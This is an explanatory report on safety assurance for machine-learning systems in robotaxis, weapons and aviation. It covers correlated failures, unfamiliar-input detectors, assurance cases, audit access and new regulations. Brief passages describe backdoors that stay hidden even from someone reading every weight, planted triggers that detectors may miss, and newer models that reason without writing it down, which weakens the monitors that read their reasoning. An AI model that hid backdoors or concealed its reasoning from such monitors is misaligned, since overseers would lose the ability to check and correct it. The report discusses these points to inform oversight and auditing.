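Some scenes are harder than others for any system. Suppose one scene in 100 is hard, and each of two systems fails on 1% of the hard scenes and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails on one scene in 10,000 overall. Even if the systems share no fault and their failures on hard scenes are independent, both fail on one hard scene in 10,000, or one scene in a million overall. That is 100 times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates, which is one in 100 million. If both systems always fail on a type of scene that occurs once in 100,000, perhaps because of low sun on a wet road, they fail together at least 1,000 times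 as often as the multiplied rate.

Image classifiers trained by D'Amour and colleagues show how often two models can fail together. Each network was wrong on about 24% of ordinary pictures, so if failures were independent, two networks would both be wrong on about 6%. But two of the networks gave different answers on only 16% of pictures. Their error rates add up to about 48%, and at most 16 points of that can come from pictures that only one network got wrong, since the answers differ on all of those. The other 32 points count each shared error twice, so both networks were wrong on at least about 16% of pictures, nearly three times the rate for independent failures. A second copy trained from a new random start is therefore a weak safeguard, though models with different designs should do better, since these networks had the same design and training data.

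*GURU* cites evidence from conventional software in nuclear power stations that faults shared by every identical copy are the main reason for simultaneous failures, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Different designs help less when a situation is hard to anticipate, because two teams working separately could easily both leave it out of their tests. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels.

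Testers cannot realistically show that two systems fail together only once in 100 million scenes, because the rule of three would require 300 million independent scenes without a joint failure. They can support a weaker claim by collecting 30 scenes in which one system failed and testing the other system on them. If it succeeds on all 30, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 10% of such scenes. If the first system fails once in 10,000 scenes, this means both fail together in fewer than about one in 100,000. Collecting 30 failures would take about 300,000 scenes, which is feasible for a company with a large fleet.

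Sensors that work in different ways, such as a camera and a radar, are more likely to fail on different scenes than two cameras are. That makes diversity worth having, but its benefit has to be measured.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Some guards are designed to detect situations the model was not trained for. The model is less likely to be right in these situations, and a guard can detect them without working out the right answer. In a set of templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. A rain sensor could help the environment guard, a check for a frozen camera image the health guard, and a limit on how far a pedestrian can move between frames the behaviour guard.

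These checks cover problems that engineers thought of in advance. A more general detector measures how different an input is from the training data. One simple version trains several networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. Another, SCOD, which Cofer lists among the tools for aviation, looks for ways to change a network's weights that would hardly alter its answers on the training data. If those same changes would alter its answer on a new input, the training data did little to determine that answer, so the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

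D'Amour and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well disagreement between networks works as a warning. A detector that raised an alarm whenever two of their networks gave different answers would flag 51% of the pictures that show objects in unusual positions and settings, and would raise false alarms on 16% of ordinary pictures. A car with this detector would repeatedly hand over to its backup unnecessarily and would still drive into about half of the unfamiliar scenes without a warning.

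Purpose-built detectors should do better, but nobody can say how often one will miss unfamiliar input in general. A detector that catches 95% of snowy scenes may catch only 20% of scenes with a fallen power line. Testers can measure the miss rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar input they have collected, and the most worrying kinds are those nobody has thought of. A planted trigger may be especially hard to catch, because it can be a slight change to an otherwise ordinary picture.

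Another approach compares what the system detects with what it predicted. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that is tracking a vehicle ahead when it suddenly stops detecting that vehicle. Real vehicles don't vanish, so something has probably come between them, such as a white truck that the camera can't distinguish from the clouds. The car can slow down before it has identified the truck. This approach fails if the car never detected the truck and the truck hides nothing the car was tracking, because the car's predictions will then match its mistaken view of the road.

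Even a good detector reduces the risk by a limited amount. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the model gets half of those wrong, and the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar scenes. If the two failures are unrelated, the model makes an undetected mistake in one unfamiliar scene in 20, or five of every million scenes. That is a tenth of the rate without the detector, but still far higher than the most demanding safety targets allow. The true rate could be higher, because a detector built from the same network may miss the same inputs that fool the model.

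### Guarding a threat identifier

Simplex needs a safe action to fall back on, and a threat identifier often has none. Blocking the response to an alarm might save an unarmed person, but it might also leave a gunman free to shoot.

Adding a second detector doesn't remove this conflict. Take the station scanner that detects 95% of guns and flags 1% of unarmed people, where ten people in a million carry a gun. Suppose the station adds another scanner with the same error rates, and that the two make mistakes independently:

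| Rule for raising an alarm | Guns detected | False alarms per million people | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 95% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 |
| Both scanners must agree | 90% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Either scanner is enough | 99.75% | 19,900 | 1 in 1,996 |

Requiring two scanners to agree before raising an alarm removes 99% of the false alarms but doubles the share of guns missed, from 5% to about 10%. Accepting an alarm from either scanner almost eliminates missed guns but doubles the false alarms. In practice both rules would help less, because the scanners may well make the same mistakes, such as both raising an alarm for a metal umbrella.

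Guards are more useful for controlling what happens after an alarm. A school's system could send every alarm to a trained staff member and have no direct way to summon armed police. When a reviewer cancels an alert, the system could also automatically withdraw any request for help, which did not happen in Baltimore County. Conventional software can enforce these rules, and engineers can verify them without defining what a gun looks like. The rules reduce the harm from a false alarm, although a slower response could lead to deaths if the gun is real.

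A weapon can have similar limits. A clock and a geofence can enforce most of the Pentagon's rule about the time and area of an attack, whatever the target-recognition model outputs. Software can also block attacks on a list of protected places, but only if the list is complete and up to date. Inside the permitted area, these checks cannot detect when the model mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

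Some evidence of identity doesn't depend on appearance. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded friend-or-foe signal, and a guard could block fire on any aircraft that answers correctly. This would protect friendly aircraft with working transponders, but an aircraft that doesn't answer might be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder.

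## Is evidence from outside enough, and what do certifiers ask for?

The safety argument for a geofence guard doesn't require evidence about the model the guard supervises, but a car's guard usually depends on a trained model to detect pedestrians. Engineers disagree about how far a safety argument can rely on evidence about that model. In practice, regulators have begun to settle this, mostly by asking manufacturers to submit a written safety argument and monitor the system after release.

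### Two ways to earn confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby call the two positions the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective. Engineers who take the dependability view try to keep faults out, catch their effects in time, or limit the damage when something fails. Aviation software relies mainly on keeping faults out, which requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a learned model that well, so they rely on guards and backups to catch its errors. In its pure form, this approach does not rely on the model for safety.

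The main strength of the dependability view is that, as with the geofence, its conclusions still hold if the model is retrained, has a planted backdoor, or comes from a vendor that won't show anyone the weights.

Engineers who take the trustworthiness view look for evidence in the model's data, training and internal workings. Their best argument is that guards for cars also need perception, so somebody still has to justify trusting a trained model. They can also point out that outside tests may not distinguish a model that recognises skin cancer from one that recognises a surgeon's ink, whereas looking through the training pictures might. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a further reason to want this evidence. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it wants the workings of AI systems open to scrutiny after a failure and considers black-box systems unsuitable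 for such uses in aviation.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence that requires. They accept that both approaches have merit and that most systems need a mixture. They describe this mixture by how much "credit" the model receives in the safety argument.

Suppose a hazard is allowed to cause harm at most once in a million demands. If engineers can show that a guard fails on at most one demand in a million, they need no evidence about the model. If they can show only that the guard catches 99 of every 100 of the model's failures, they must also show that the model fails on at most one demand in 10,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, instead of the three million needed without a guard. Even a mediocre guard can therefore make it feasible to test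 the model enough, provided engineers measured the guard on the model's actual failures. At the airliner level of one in a billion, engineers would still need about 30 million failure-free trials of the model with the same guard.

### What an auditor can learn from queries

Outside auditors often see only a model's answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this "black-box" access is too little. They distinguish it from white-box access, where auditors can also see the weights and internal activity, and from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

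White-box access, which includes the model's weights, makes attacks much easier to find. To alter a picture so that a detector misses a pedestrian, an auditor needs to know how the detector's score responds to each of the picture's 150,528 numbers. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass through the network give all of those responses. With queries alone, the simplest method is to change one number at a time, which takes 150,529 queries for a single step of the attack. More efficient methods use fewer queries but only estimate the responses. Failing to find an attack through queries is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find one with the weights.

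For a driving model, the training records may be more useful than the weights. An auditor who can count the wheelchair users in the training data can see in minutes if there are too few. An auditor who can only query the model would have to suspect that gap first and then collect pictures to test it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that testing from outside is the minimum for any informative audit. Auditors can use the same methods on every kind of model and can look for problems before the system has harmed anyone. Test results also show what the system does, unlike documents, which describe what its makers meant it to do.

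This last advantage holds only for the inputs an auditor tries, and only if the system behaves in the audit as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. An auditor who queries a company's server faces the same problem, since the auditor may not know whether customers get the same version.

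The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one sets a minimum for access and the other shows why auditors often need more. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors inspect a model without leaking it, which partly answers the companies' objection about trade secrets. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors stay hidden even from someone who can read every weight, so an auditor worried about a dishonest supplier would need control over the training, including its random numbers.

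### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. A complete explanation would give engineers the understanding that, on the dependability view, they lack. But two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to bring benefits within 6 to 18 months.

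Both teams study language models. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that outside monitoring may be getting worse. Monitors can read a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants more monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It already runs some in production, though Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

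This loss does not affect a pedestrian detector, which produces no written reasoning. It could affect driving models built on language models if their makers were relying on written explanations as evidence that the model had understood a scene.

Interpretability is better at refuting claims about a detector than at proving them. Suppose engineers claim that a network recognises people by their body shape. They can erase a pedestrian's shadow from a picture and run the network again. If it no longer detects the pedestrian, the claim is false, and they have found a fault that ordinary tests in sunny weather would miss. If it still does, they have ruled out only one of many possible shortcuts. Such findings can still help a great deal after an accident, when engineers need to know whether a repair has fixed the cause. Lindsey's team now spends much of its effort on this kind of investigation.

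### An assurance case for the pedestrian detector

An assurance case shows where each kind of evidence fits. Engineers state a top claim and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. They often diagram the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

Take a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h on dry city streets in daylight. The top claim is that it kills a pedestrian because its detector failed no more than once in 100 million hours. That is a tenth of the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour that the European Commission mentions for the whole vehicle. With a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop. The evidence here is invented, but a large company could collect it:

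| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector reports every pedestrian by 40 metres, the car can stop | Braking tests and the 31-metre calculation | People who step out closer than that |
| The recorded encounters resemble those the car will meet | Counts of children, wheelchairs, clothing and lighting, compared with surveys of the streets | Situations that nobody recorded |
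| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 7,000 | 30 misses in 300,000 independent encounters | Depends on the encounters being representative |
| Emergency braking prevents a collision after at least nine in ten misses | Success in all 30 of the missed encounters | Thirty encounters are few |
| The car on the road still matches the car that engineers tested | Version records and monitoring | Slow changes in streets, sensors or people |

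The third and fourth rows put the collision rate below one in 70,000 encounters. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once an hour, and one collision in ten is fatal, the evidence supports an upper limit of about one death in 700,000 hours. The top claim is about 140 times stricter than that.

Writing out the case shows this gap before anyone is hurt. More testing is one way to narrow it. Limiting the car to 30 km/h is another, because it would then need only 13 metres to stop and fewer collisions would be fatal. A better backup would also help.

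The weakest subclaim is the second, that the recorded encounters resemble the real ones. If one encounter in 1,000 were of a kind nobody recorded, and the detector missed half of those people, its true miss rate would be at least one in 2,000. That is three and a half times the limit in the table, and another 300,000 encounters from the same source would not reveal it. Driving in new places or searching for failures might. Engineers can look for other sources of doubt along the chain of uncertainty that Burton and Herd traced from the street to the sensor to the decision.

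No amount of searching can show that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to argue against a case as hard as they can and accept it only when no credible doubt that would overturn its conclusion remains. For a detector on open streets, an honest case has to record the list's completeness as an unresolved doubt and rely on the backup and monitoring to limit the damage.

### AMLAS

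Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in six stages and illustrates it with a road-sign detector.

For the robotaxi, engineers would first define the detector's role in the car and the hazards it could contribute to. They would then turn a requirement on the car, such as avoiding pedestrians, into one they can check on the model, such as reporting every pedestrian by the time the car is 40 metres away. The third stage deals with the data, the fourth with the choices made in training, and the fifth with tests on images the model has not seen. In the last stage, engineers check that the detector still works once installed in the car. Each stage produces evidence and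 comes with a template argument to fill in. If the tests showed that the detector missed some people carrying umbrellas, for example, engineers would go back and revise the requirement, gather more images and retrain the model.

The method keeps engineers from confusing accuracy with safety. A sign detector can pass a test of its labels by reading a sign correctly, but still put the sign in the wrong place. On a motorway, a car might then obey a sign meant for vehicles leaving at the next junction and stop on the main carriageway.

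AMLAS belongs to the trustworthiness side because it is meant to earn credit for the model. But it starts from the whole vehicle, so a good backup can lower the performance required of the detector. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, and say it is not aimed at large language models. They also warn that engineers who reuse an argument where it does not fit may reach a dangerous conclusion. A template can include a step for arguing that the data are representative, but engineers still have to find out what the data lack.

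### What the rules for cars require

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which exclude systems that only assist a driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and show that its tests and simulations are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must also record safety data and keep monitoring the cars after they enter service.

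According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects reports of the forum's sessions, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits a technology that nobody can test exhaustively, but it also makes the result depend heavily on how well an authority can challenge a manufacturer's argument.

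The benchmark is also debatable. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and a proposed change to the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply that idea. They could start from real drivers' crash records or from a description of how a careful driver behaves, and neither approach would be preferred. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates vary widely even within San Francisco, so the choice of crash records can matter a good deal.

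The forum adopted the same text under two international agreements. Countries in the first, from 1958, recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. One authority's judgement of a safety case may therefore determine which cars are allowed on the road in dozens of countries. The United States, China and Canada voted under the second, from 1998, which has no such recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own national process, and must notify the forum if it cannot adopt the rules.

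CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes an official who expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. UN News put the date about a month after the vote, but January fits the six-month waiting period in the 1958 agreement.

Regulators are already discussing end-to-end driving, in which one trained model turns camera images into steering and braking. Japan gathered views from governments and industry, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Participants broadly agreed that the new rules can cover such cars without treating them as a special case, and that manufacturers should be able to explain a failure well enough to find its root cause. Japan wants to explore this further and possibly amend the rules. A requirement to find root causes would push the rules towards evidence about the model itself. Investigators could trace Uber's Tempe crash to a lost record of movement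 because the system had separate parts, but an end-to-end model may have no such record to examine.

Manufacturers can also use two voluntary documents. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case covering the whole autonomous vehicle and lists topics the case must address, but sets no pass marks for performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their requirements, data, testing and monitoring. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

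### What aviation regulators are preparing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks more directly about the model. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions for applicants about how they chose and labelled their data, how they showed that the model generalises and withstands disturbances, and how they will detect any decline in its performance in service. EASA's reason is that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. It also asks what evidence an authority can review directly and what needs independent assessment, a question also at issue in the debate over audit access.

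EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the AI. It suggests that software tools that aviation organisations use in their work may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies the output. If people act on the output without such a check, the tool should be approved to a level that matches the risk. A supporter of the dependability view would say much the same.

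Most of this is still guidance or proposal. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. A new edition of EASA's technical guidance, which covers systems that work with little or no human involvement, was open for comment until August 2026.

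Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee formed in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gives June 2026 as the target publication date.

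The five routes ask for different mixtures of evidence:

| Route | Process | Model | Whole system | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Yes | Where the safety case relies on it | Main focus | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Main focus | The AI's part in the vehicle | Published, voluntary |
| EASA guidance | Yes | Data, generalisation and robustness | Human role and monitoring | Proposals, with binding rules to follow |
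| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Main focus | Yes | Works alongside existing aircraft standards | Draft in 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 |
| UN rules | Audited management system | Where the safety case relies on it | Tests and monitoring | Adopted, due to take effect in January 2027 |

All five ask for evidence about process. An auditor can check this kind of evidence fairly easily, but it is the least informative kind about any particular model. An audit of the training procedure would have given the same result for all 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' networks, although some performed better than others on pixelated images.

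### Thresholds that trigger action

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold at which the claim comes into doubt. UL 4600 relies on these indicators, and the UN's draft guidance also covers them. The operator decides in advance which value matters and what to do when the cars reach it, whereas an ordinary performance figure may drift for months while people debate what it means.

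According to the robotaxi's safety case, the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 7,000. Software can check this in service by searching each day's recordings for people whom the car clearly detected at 10 metres but had not reported by 40 metres. They were probably already there at 40 metres, so the software can count each one as a miss. If the true rate is exactly one in 7,000, a fleet with 70,000 pedestrian encounters a week would record about ten misses in an average week.

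The operator might set the threshold at 20 misses a week and, when the count reaches it, withdraw the cars from the conditions in which the misses occurred, such as low sun, until engineers have found the cause. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, chance alone will produce 20 or more misses in about one week in 290, so needless withdrawals will be rare. If the true rate is three times the limit, the count will reach 20 in 98% of weeks. If it is double the limit, the count will reach 20 in about half of weeks.

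This indicator omits people the car never detected, so the operator needs another source of data, such as a second sensor or a staff review of a random sample of the recordings.

The operator can use other indicators to check the assumptions in the case. For example, the calculation assumed that the robotaxi would have to brake for a pedestrian once an hour. The operator can count how often this happens, in case people start stepping out in front of the robotaxi more often.

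For some events, a single occurrence should be enough to trigger action. Eight weeks passed between the first school-bus incident that Waymo detected and the day the last affected car got corrected software. If that incident had immediately led to an investigation and a return to the previous software, the fault might have lasted days instead of weeks.

Airlines have long worked in a similar way. They report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying while they are made. This supports Vassilev's advice to keep testing after release. Repairing faults after a failure helps little where the first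 failure could kill many people, so indicators should be based on events that come well before a crash.

### When an update reopens the case

Engineers don't have to redo the whole case after an update, because it shows which claims depend on what has changed. A new braking system affects the claims about stopping distance and the backup. In a new city, the recorded encounters may no longer be representative, which puts the miss rate and the backup's success rate in doubt. A new camera puts the same claims in doubt even if the streets are unchanged. Engineers should also reopen a claim when the indicator used to monitor it crosses its threshold, or when a newly published attack is one the claim assumed nobody could carry out.

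After retraining the detector, engineers would expect to measure its miss rate again, but they may overlook the need to retest the backup, whose software has not changed. The backup succeeded in the 30 encounters where the old detector missed someone, but the new detector will miss different people. If more of them are standing still beside metal railings, for instance, where radar has trouble picking them out, the backup may now fail in half of those encounters. To restore the subclaim, engineers have to collect misses from the new detector and run the backup on them. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting another 30 takes about 300,000 encounters after every retraining.
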